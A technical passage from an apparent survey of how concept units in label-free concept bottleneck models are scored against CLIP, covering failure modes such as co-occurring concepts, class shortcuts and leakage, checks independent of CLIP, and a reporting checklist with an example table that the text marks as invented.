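| CUB (birds) | 312 | 24.4% | 75.8% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 49.0% | 90.1% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 58.9% | 95.6% |

Coin flips would get 50% of yes-or-no labels right, so the measure behind the 24.4% is probably stricter than ordinary accuracy. Fine-grained bird attributes are the hardest in this comparison. Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts. "A red wing" would therefore score too high for a red bird with black wings, and a unit trained on those scores would respond to birds that are mostly red.

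CLIP has a similar difficulty with other kinds of attribute. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares three labelling models on three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated objects, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. Each cell gives precision, the share of a model's positive labels that are right, followed by recall, the share of actual positives that it finds.

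| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA, which answers questions about images | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

None of the three models is best on every dataset. Grounding DINO is excellent on birds, but all three do badly on rendered shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect the style of the images is the cause, since the models must have seen plenty of colours and simple shapes in training. They didn't test larger models, which might do better.

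Debole and colleagues also trained label-free CBMs on the human-defined concepts and measured how well the units separate images with a concept from images without it. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is normally the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. The label-free units averaged 0.31 on Shapes3d, 0.41 on CelebA and 0.25 on CUB, compared with 0.99, 0.75 and 0.91 for units trained on human labels.

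Random activations normally have an AUC of 0.5, so these values would mean that the label-free units rank images backwards on average. That seems unlikely, and the paper may use a different scale. The gap between the two kinds of unit is easier to trust than the absolute values. This gap was hard to see from class predictions, because the label-free models predicted classes almost as well as the human-labelled ones on Shapes3d and CUB, and better on CelebA.

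### Units that follow a co-occurring concept

A unit can also pass for the wrong reason when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose 10% of the probing images contain a boat, all of them on water, and another 5% show water alone. A unit labelled "a boat" in fact detects water. Its correlation with a flawless profile for "a boat" is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.85}{0.15\times0.90}}\approx0.79$$

Few unrelated candidates will come close to that. If the vocabulary lacks "water", the unit will probably pass at k = 1. If "water" is a candidate, it ranks first with a correlation of 1, but "a boat" may well be second, in which case the unit still passes at k = 5. Only the 5% of images with water and no boat can distinguish a water detector from a boat detector.

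Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how much of a concept detector's accuracy can come from such companions. They worked with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's activations, for 148 kinds of object. For each object, such as a horse, the experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly marks as containing one.
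3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false alarms from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of which contain a horse.

The second probe was trained without any pictures of horses, so it could learn only what makes a picture look likely to contain one. Such probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The weights of the two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting.

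People labelled these images, so the problem can occur without a faulty labelling model. But each probe was trained on only 100 images, while a bottleneck unit usually learns from thousands, which are more likely to include horses and fields separately.

Concept units in CBMs seem to depend heavily on context. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the scores of label-free models kept 87–90% of their value after the researchers deleted the image region showing the concept.

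### Units that stand for a class

The class is often the most useful cue that occurs alongside a concept. A unit labelled "hooked beak" might recognise the species and return the beak value typical of that species, without using the beak in the image.

Suppose the unit's activation for each image equals the average CLIP score of "hooked beak" over that image's species. If η² is the share of the variance in the "hooked beak" profile that lies between species, the correlation between the unit and the profile is η. When that share is 70%, the correlation is √0.7, or about 0.84.

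For a rival m, the correlation is $\eta_m\,\rho_m$, where $\eta_m^2$ is the corresponding share for the rival's profile and $\rho_m$ is the correlation between the species averages of the two phrases. If the shares are about equal, the intended label ranks first because $\rho_m$ is below 1. A bottleneck made entirely of species detectors could therefore score well on both measures, provided the species averages differ enough between concepts.

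Human labels can encourage the same shortcut. CUB gives every image of a species the same majority-vote labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, often because the part is hidden or males and females look different. Yet the standard CBM in their comparison matched the species-level labels 94.8% of the time. They point out that a unit that followed only what each photograph shows could not match them that often, so the units must use cues to the species.

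To find out which cues the units used, they built a model in which each unit takes its value from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so the location of the evidence is known exactly. They checked how often this patch lay close to the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, it did so for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Units for bodies, wings and tails mostly used the head, which is highly distinctive of the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

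The patches also limit how much information about the species a unit can carry. Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores alone. It reached 72% accuracy when the units could use the whole image and 43% when they were limited to 33-pixel patches. The best classifier trained on the human annotations of each photograph reached 37.5%. Much of the species information in the whole-image units therefore seems to come from outside the annotated concepts, although some of it may be visible detail that yes-or-no annotations leave out.

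### Units with a second meaning

A unit may respond to its own concept and to something else as well. Let its standardised activation be

$$q=a\,p_1+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,p_2$$

where $p_1$ is the profile of "striped fur", $p_2$ is the profile of "dry grass", and the two are standardised and uncorrelated. The unit's correlations with them are a and $\sqrt{1-a^2}$. With a = 0.8, these are 0.8 and 0.6. The intended label ranks first, so both scores are perfect, although 36% of the variance in the unit's activations comes from grass.

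The intended label ranks above "dry grass" as long as a is above 0.71, so the second concept can account for almost half of the variance. If that half is spread over several concepts, each has a smaller correlation and the intended label leads by more. For example, a unit with a = 0.5 and 75 other unrelated concepts, each contributing 1% of the variance, would have a correlation of 0.5 with its intended label and 0.1 with each of the others.

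Some labels have two meanings. A unit trained on CLIP's scores for "a crane" may learn to respond to both birds and building sites, and the test compares it with a profile that mixes the two in the same way.

Debole and colleagues measured this kind of mixing against human labels. They trained a random forest to predict the true concepts from the units and checked whether each unit helped predict one concept or many. The score is 1 if every unit is informative about a single concept and 0 if every unit is equally informative about all of them. Label-free units scored 0.28 on Shapes3d, 0.29 on CelebA and 0.19 on CUB. Units trained on human labels scored 0.99, 0.74 and 0.75. Their scores may be well below 1 on CelebA's faces and CUB's birds because the labels in those datasets are correlated.

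### Class information in the strength of an activation

Even a unit that responds to the right concept can carry other information about the class. Suppose the "striped fur" unit has an activation of 5.0 for zebras, 5.2 for tigers and 5.4 for tabby cats. A user would read all three as "striped", but the final layer can use the small differences to tell the animals apart. Leakage is when concept scores pass on class information that their labels don't describe, as in this example.

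A small extra signal in a unit barely changes either score. If the signal has 2% of the variance of the rest of the unit's activation and is unrelated to it, the unit's correlation with its concept is multiplied by 1/√1.02, a drop of about 1%, which rarely changes a rank. But a bottleneck has hundreds of units, and the final layer can add up the small signals from all of them.

To estimate how much the exact concept scores add, Saralajew and colleagues predicted the species first from those scores and then from the same scores reduced to yes or no. For a standard CBM trained on annotations of individual photographs, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.1%. For a concept embedding model, which also gives the final layer a vector for each concept, it fell from 52.2% to 38.8%. With species-level labels, the drop was under one percentage point for both models, because the yes-or-no pattern already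 identifies the species and the exact values add little.

They also found a likely channel, the length of the backbone's feature vector. A unit's activation is the dot product of its weights and this vector, so it grows with the vector's length. In a standard CBM, the length had a correlation of 0.575 with the number of fully active concepts. Removing the effect of length removed this saturation, but class accuracy collapsed, so the length must have carried class information.

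Debole and colleagues found that leakage varies widely between datasets. Their measure compares how well one can predict the class from the units with how well one can predict it from the true concept labels, starting with the concepts least related to the class. It runs from 0 to 1, and label-free models scored 0.64 on Shapes3d, 0.53 on CelebA and 0.01 on CUB.

Leakage and a false label are separate faults. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained units that matched the true concepts of Elements without error, and the final layer still used leaked information. Leakage is not always harmful. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument that a model may need some of it when the concept list omits things that matter for the task. Users should still know about it, because an explanation that lists "striped fur" is incomplete if the unit's exact value also points to "tiger".

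### When a sound unit fails

The second unit in the stripes example failed because of CLIP's error. When a unit detects its concept perfectly, its correlation with the concept's CLIP profile equals that profile's correlation with the truth. Suppose this correlation is 0.15 for "hooked beak", while the profile for "a hawk" has a correlation of 0.60 with the presence of a hooked beak. A perfect hooked-beak unit then gets the label "a hawk". If four more phrases about birds of prey exceed 0.15, the unit also fails at k = 5.

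The scores are most likely to be wrong in specialist fields. Selvaraj and colleagues tested PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology images, on the attributes of white blood cells. Its accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary image network and 64.2% for their own method, which adds a small number of human labels to PLIP. If PLIP's scores were used to judge units from either of the better models, some correct units would probably fail.

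Unusual images can have the same effect even for simple concepts. CLIP surely learned the word "red", yet its labels for Shapes3d were right less than a third of the time. A CBM trained on the dataset's true labels had an AUC of 0.99, but many of its units might still fail a test based on CLIP.

False failures make some comparisons unfair. On CUB, Debole and colleagues found an AUC of 0.79 for units trained on Grounding DINO's labels and 0.25 for label-free units trained on CLIP's scores. A CLIP-based test could still rank the label-free units higher, because they were trained on scores from the same model. The same bias would apply to any comparison between label-free units and units trained on human annotations.

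### Does a different judge help?

The natural remedy is to train on one model and test with another, as Javadi and colleagues appear to have done with SigLIP and CLIP. A simple calculation shows when this works. Let the teacher's profile be t + e and the judge's profile t + e′, where t is the true concept and e and e′ are the two models' errors. Suppose the errors are unrelated to t, have s² times its variance, and have a correlation of r with each other. The judge's profile then has these correlations with the two kinds of unit:

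$$\text{copy of the teacher: }\frac{1+r s^2}{1+s^2}\qquad\qquad \text{perfect detector: }\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

The table gives the values when the errors are as large as the signal, so s² = 1.

| Correlation of the two models' errors | Copy of the teacher | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher and judge are the same) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

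When the same model fills both roles, the copy always scores higher than the true detector. A different judge ranks the true detector higher only if r is below a threshold of about 0.41, which rises to as much as 0.5 when the errors are small. Even then the copy may pass, because a correlation of 0.50 can rank first if no rival has a higher one.

CLIP and SigLIP both learned from large collections of images paired with text, so they will share some errors. Photographs of boats nearly always show water, and captions seldom say which part of a bird is red. Such data does little to teach either model to separate a boat from its surroundings or a wing from a body. The models are less likely to share errors that come from one model's size, resolution or training run, so scoring with a second model should expose more of those.

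Written words in images may be another shared weakness. CLIP can mistake a word in a picture for the thing it names. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that label-free training can pass this bias on to a backbone that didn't have it. A scoring model trained on captioned images may well have the bias too, and would then score the same pictures highly.

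Sammani and colleagues avoid CLIP in another way. They train a small network to map an ordinary image classifier's features into the space of a text encoder, using only the class names and the classifier's own predictions. Concepts such as "fins" or "orange" then get their scores from being near class names such as "goldfish" in that space. This method would not inherit CLIP's errors about images. But it learns about concepts only through the classes, so it might be especially likely to give a high score to a "fins" unit that actually recognises goldfish.

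## Checks that do not depend on CLIP, and what to report

Detecting that a unit has copied CLIP's mistakes requires evidence from outside CLIP. The checks below are listed roughly from least to most effort. The first few still use CLIP or a similar model, but they take minutes and can reveal errors in the test itself.

### Controls

A good first control is to replace every unit's weights with random numbers, keep the labels and compute both scores again. Top-k accuracy should fall to about k/M, and the CLIP cosine score to about the average for shuffled labels. If the random units score much higher than that, the code is probably leaking the correct label into the scores, for example by ranking a unit with constant output first.

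Shuffling the labels among the units is useful for the cosine score, as described earlier. It adds nothing for top-k accuracy if the vocabulary is the model's own concept list, because a randomly chosen label is in a unit's top k with probability k/M. With an outside vocabulary, the shuffled accuracy can be higher than k/M, because the intended labels may be vaguer than the other candidates and match many units.

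A second text encoder such as mpnet can't correct the assigned labels, because they still come from P. To check the labels, the evaluator needs to compute P with a second vision-language model.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example of such a comparison. Its network combines concept units with features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features. The concept units learned from CLIP ViT-B/16, and the main evaluation used CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model from the same family. The paper then repeated the evaluation with other models, seven in total. It measured how strongly each unit matches its best candidate, which differs from both CLIP cosine similarity and top-k concept accuracy.

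The new network averaged between 0.244 and 0.347 depending on the judge, so values from different judges aren't comparable. However, its score was 1.51 to 1.58 times the ordinary autoencoder's with every judge. The ratio was 1.55 with ViT-B/16, the model used in training, so using that model as the judge gave the new network no visible advantage. This is weaker evidence about concept units than it seems, because about 30,000 of the network's 32,000 units are autoencoder features kept for their high scores.

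### Human concept labels

Some datasets, such as CUB and CelebA, come with human concept labels. For others, someone has to label a few hundred images. The evaluator can then compare a unit's activations with the human labels, which would expose the "striped fur" unit that responds to spots. This check doesn't require the unit itself to have a label, so it avoids assuming that one phrase describes everything the unit does.

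Many common metrics are unsuitable for the comparison. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. In the table, recall is the share of the activating pictures that show the concept, and precision is the share of pictures with the concept that activate the unit. Many papers swap these two terms. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both show the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

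| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the right label for a unit is "pet", only IoU singles it out. "Animal" is too broad but has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have the same precision.

They turned this idea into two tests. The missing-labels test takes the correct concept labels for a neuron and deletes about half of the positive ones at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, as if it were too broad. A reliable metric's score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on neurons from vision and language models, including CBM units, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001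 for over 90% of the neurons in every test.

Five of the 18 metrics passed:

- correlation
- cosine
- IoU
- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall

WPMI, one of the matching functions described earlier, passed with some settings and failed with others. The cosine on this list compares a unit's activations with concept labels, image by image, so its result doesn't support using the CLIP cosine score, which compares two phrases.

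Accuracy and AUC fail mainly because of rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, and a unit activates at 1 on those ten and 0 on the rest. The table shows what happens to each metric when the labels are wrong.

| Metric | Correct labels | Half the positive labels missing | Twice as many positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
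| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 9,990 images without the concept dominate accuracy, and they also keep AUC high when labels are missing, so AUC can't detect a label that is too narrow. If a unit labelled "a beagle" responds to every dog, and beagles appear in 0.1% of the images and dogs in 1%, its AUC is 0.995 but its IoU is 0.10. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tested AUC with the roles reversed, using the labels to predict strong activations. That version fails the extra-labels test instead.

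Rare concepts also require more labelling, because a random sample of 500 images would contain only about five examples of a concept with a frequency of 1%. Labelling the most strongly activating images plus a random sample reduces the work but biases the results. When Oikarinen, Yan and Weng computed correlation on such a mixture, it fell in only 60% of cases in the extra-labels test, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. Weighting the images corrects this bias. If someone labels the top 100 of 10,000 images and 400 of the other 9,900, each of the 400 should count 24.75 times.

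Human labels don't solve the problem of concepts that occur together. In the earlier example, a water detector labelled "a boat" had a correlation of 0.79 with flawless boat labels. To tell whether a unit detects boats or water, we need images that contain only one of them.

### Images with one attribute changed

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduces 38,400 such images of birds. Each shows one of 33 CUB species with a single attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A unit that recognises blue jays and returns their usual attributes will get the crown colour wrong.

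Image generators often draw an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues generate two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts what noise to remove from each picture. Where the two predictions are similar, the method uses their average, which carries the yellow crown over to the blue jay. It loosens this link as the pictures take shape, then discards the second picture.

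A visual question-answering model then checked the pictures for the new attribute, and the researchers kept only the 50 most convincing of every 500. People examined a sample for each attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes that were often wrong.

The benchmark has two scores. S⁺ is the share of images in which a model detects the new attribute, and S⁻ is the share in which it doesn't report the old one. The table shows four models trained on species-level labels, including a concept embedding model (CEM).

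| | S⁺ | S⁻ | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, units and classifier trained separately | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, trained jointly | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM, one network per concept | 0.4% | 100% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model has a lower S⁺ than coin flips would. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a model that rarely predicts any attribute scores lower on S⁺ but higher on S⁻. Comparing how often a model predicts the new attribute and the old one is more informative. The separately trained CBM predicts the new attribute in 40.8% of images and the old one in 48.4%, although the old one is no longer there. This is strong evidence that its units rely on the species. The CEM predicts the new attribute in 45.7% of images and the old one in 12.8%, so its concept scores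 do respond to the change, though much less reliably than people do.

In the same test, CLIP and SigLIP were much less reliable judges than people. When they had to choose among the attributes for one body part or "none", CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the new attribute 39.2% of the time and the best SigLIP model 45.7%, compared with 92.4% for people. The two models picked the old attribute 26.9% and 18.3% of the time, compared with 9.3% by chance. Both therefore lean towards the species' usual appearance, and a second judge that shares this error won't reveal it.

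Label-free units have no natural threshold for "present", so S⁺ and S⁻ don't apply to them directly. An evaluator could instead check how often the "yellow crown" unit responds more strongly to blue jays with a yellow crown than to blue jays with some other changed attribute. Using generated images for both groups keeps their style the same.

### Generated images of a concept

SUB covers only birds, but an image generator can draw examples of almost any concept. Ji and colleagues use this to compute an activation rate, which they report beside the CLIP and mpnet cosines. For each concept, Stable Diffusion generates G images. If $T_j$ is the threshold that unit j exceeds on only 1% of the probing images, the rate is

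$$\text{activation rate}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathbf 1\big[\,q_j(x_g)>T_j\,\big]$$

where $q_j(x_g)$ is the unit's activation on generated image g. For one neuron, the highly activating images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so only the second description held up.

Methods with almost the same cosine score can have very different activation rates. On an ImageNet network with 3,000 common words as candidates, CLIP-Dissect has a CLIP cosine of 0.787 and the new method 0.791, but their mean activation rates are 57.9% and 86.3%. This comparison favours the new method because it discards descriptions with a below-average rate and then recomputes the mean, which raises its rate from 72.9%. The cosines and the rates also come from different layers, because only the final layer has the known correct labels that the cosine needs. In a bottleneck,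 an evaluator can compute both scores for the same units.

A high rate shows that the concept activates the unit, but not that it is the only thing that does. The "pets" unit would have a perfect rate for "dog", which is why Oikarinen, Yan and Weng warn that tests on generated images favour labels that are too narrow. For a "striped fur" unit, the evaluator should also generate images of spotted fur, plain fur and striped cloth. If spotted fur activates the unit just as often, the label is wrong or at least incomplete.

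Stable Diffusion also encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so the method isn't fully independent of CLIP. Someone needs to check that the pictures show the concept. In unusual domains, the network being tested may also respond differently to generated pictures than to real ones. CLIP-Dissect's mean rate was 43.2% on a network for satellite photographs, compared with 56.9% on one for ordinary scenes. Ji and colleagues show that the generated pictures differ from the real ones in perspective and texture.

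### Location, purity and leakage

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) combined several checks into one suite, which includes neither the CLIP cosine score nor top-k accuracy. One of its measures is an average cosine between image regions, computed using DINOv2, a network trained only on images. They tested six CBMs trained on human concept labels, using CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. In the last two datasets, people have outlined object parts.

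On SUB, which is part of the suite, all six models reported the old attribute more often than the new one. The CEM had an S⁺ of 32.6% and an S⁻ of 52.3%. These scores are much worse than in Bader and colleagues' test, so a result for one trained model may not apply to another of the same type.

Alshami and colleagues check where the evidence for a concept lies by computing saliency maps for each unit and measuring the share of the maps' positive values that falls inside the outlined part. With Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, this share was 26–40% on CUB, 11–17% on PartImageNet and 6–7% on Pascal-Part, although most of the models had a concept accuracy of at least 95%.

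Like the CLIP cosine score, this measure needs a floor. A map spread evenly over the image would score the part's share of the image area, so low values are normal for small parts. The scores also depend on the saliency method. With Guided Grad-CAM, the shares on CUB rose to 53–68%. On Pascal-Part, the Grad-CAM ranking of the six models had a correlation of −0.37 with the ranking from a third method. The measure is therefore better for finding units whose saliency clearly falls in the wrong place than for ranking models.

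Purity measures whether each true concept has one unit to itself. For true concept i and unit j, the agreement is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+H(c^*_i\mid c_j)+H(c_j\mid c^*_i)}$$

where $c^*_i$ is the true concept, $c_j$ is the unit's output and H(a | b) is the uncertainty about a that remains once we know b. Purity is the gap between a concept's best and second-best agreement, averaged over concepts. If two units respond to the same concept, the gap is near zero, even if both have the right label in their top 5.

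Two units with swapped labels can still have perfect purity, because the formula doesn't depend on which unit is the best match. Top-1 accuracy would catch the swap, so the two measures complement each other. Purity also depends on how common the concepts are, so comparing it across datasets can be misleading. For two unrelated concepts with perfect units, and with uncertainty measured in bits, the gap is 0.67 if each concept appears in half the images but only 0.14 if each appears in 1% of them.

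For leakage, Alshami and colleagues compare what a unit reveals about the class y with what the true concept reveals:

$$\text{leakage}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(c_i,y)-I(c^*_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about y. Suppose there are four equally common animals, two of them striped. The true value of "striped fur" halves the possibilities, so it provides one of the two bits needed to identify the animal. If the unit's exact value differs for each animal, it provides both bits, and the leakage is 0.5.

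Three of the models were "hard", meaning their units pass on only a yes or a no. These models had almost no leakage and higher purity. The "soft" models, whose units pass on exact scores, leaked more. The effect on class accuracy is clearest on PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier that receives the true concepts reaches only about 12%, and the hard models reached 9–10%. The soft models reached 71–75%, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the concept names don't describe. Their concept accuracy was still 98–99%.

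### Exchanging concept detectors

Training the same model several times allows another check. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) connect the concept units of one trained CBM to the final classifier of another with the same concept list. Class accuracy should hardly change if "yellow crown" means the same thing in both models, but should fall sharply if each model's units encode information in a way that only its own classifier can use.

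The experiment used pictures of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, and varied the weight given to the concept labels during training.

| Weight of the concept labels | Accuracy with own classifier | Accuracy after exchange | Units agree with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With a low weight, the units agree with the true concepts about as well as coin flips would, but each model still classifies almost perfectly with its own classifier.

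On CUB with full weight on the concept labels, exchange lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points, from 70.7% to 70.2%. This is compatible with the SUB results because the two tests detect different faults. All the CUB models learned from the same concept labels, which identify the species almost perfectly, so they can share the shortcut of recognising the species. Exchange can't reveal a shared shortcut. For the same reason, label-free models trained on the same CLIP scores could all copy CLIP's mistakes and still pass. Their units also need standardising before an exchange, because cosine cubed doesn't constrain each unit's scale or mean.

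Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also checked whether the classifier relies on which concepts are present or only on how many. When they scrambled the order of the true concepts at its input, accuracy fell from at least 98% to about 0.5%, the chance level for 200 species. CLIP cosine similarity and top-k concept accuracy can't test this because neither uses the final layer.

Repeated training also shows which units are unstable. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model predicted the wrong species. Anyone who has trained several models can, with little extra work, list the units whose outputs differ most between them.

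### Human raters

Human ratings are the most direct check on whether a label would mislead a user, but the usual design is biased. Raters typically see only the images that activate a unit most and say whether the label fits, as in Oikarinen and colleagues' study of their ImageNet model. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that this measures only recall, which never fell in the extra-labels test. Raters would accept "animal" for the "pets" unit, although it is too broad, because every image they saw would show an animal.

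The images that activate a unit most strongly can also share an incidental feature. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so someone who sees only the top images might call it a cat neuron. Their method therefore finds, for each top image, the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. If that image shows a cat without a carton, it is clear that the neuron responds to the carton.

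They use these contrast images to generate and choose labels automatically, but the images would also improve a study with human raters. One possible design for a bottleneck is as follows:

1. Draw 50 units at random, so that nobody can choose the ones that look best.
2. For each unit, mix its ten most activating images with ten contrast images. Choose the contrast images with DINOv2 instead of CLIP to keep the check independent.
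3. Ask three people whether the intended label applies to each image, without showing them the activations.
4. Give some of the units a wrong label, to find out how readily the raters agree with anything.

This takes 3,000 judgements. If the label applies to nine of the ten top images and seven of the ten contrast images, the unit misses many examples of its concept or responds to something else. With 50 units, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to find a serious problem but not to compare two similar models.

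### What to report

A report on the two scores should include these items:

- Text encoder and template: both change the cosine of the same pair of labels.
- Matching function and probing images: changing either can turn correct labels into wrong ones.
- The number of candidates M and how the developer filtered them: longer lists and near-synonyms lower top-k accuracy even if the units stay the same.
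- Units removed: deleting badly fitting units can raise both averages.
- Floor: without it, a reader can't tell how far a cosine is above that of unrelated labels.
- Chance level: with a short candidate list, many units pass by luck.
- Intervals: a difference of a few points may be noise, especially if many labels are related.
- The judge's relation to the training signal: a unit can pass by copying the judge's mistakes if the same or a similar model trained it.
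- One check independent of CLIP: neither score can show that CLIP itself recognises the concept.

Here is an invented example for a label-free CBM with 600 concepts and 100 classes.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Text encoder and template | CLIP ViT-B/16, labels without a template |
| Matching function and images | Correlation, 10,000 test images |
| Candidates | M = 700: 600 concepts and 100 class names, after removing concepts with a text similarity above 0.9 |
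| Units | 600 trained, 40 removed for a fit below 0.45, 560 kept |
| Top-1 accuracy | 62.0% of kept units, 59.2% of all units |
| Top-5 accuracy | 82.0% of kept units (95% interval 77.5–86.5%, grouped by related concepts), 79.5% of all units |
| Chance level for top-5 | 0.7%; random units scored 0.7% |
| CLIP cosine score | 0.916 for kept units (95% interval 0.902–0.930), 0.908 for all units |
| Floor | 0.66; rescaled score 0.75 for kept units |
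| Judge and training signal | Trained on SigLIP scores, judged with CLIP; both models learned from image-text pairs |
| Independent check | Raters confirmed the labels of 29 of 50 randomly chosen kept units (58%, 95% interval 44–71%) |
| Agreement between checks | 41 of the 50 units passed at k = 5, and raters rejected the labels of 14 of those 41 |

Raters rejected 14 of the labels that passed at k = 5, or about a third (last row), though about four in five labels would seem sound from the scores alone. The next step would be to compare those 14 labels with their images.
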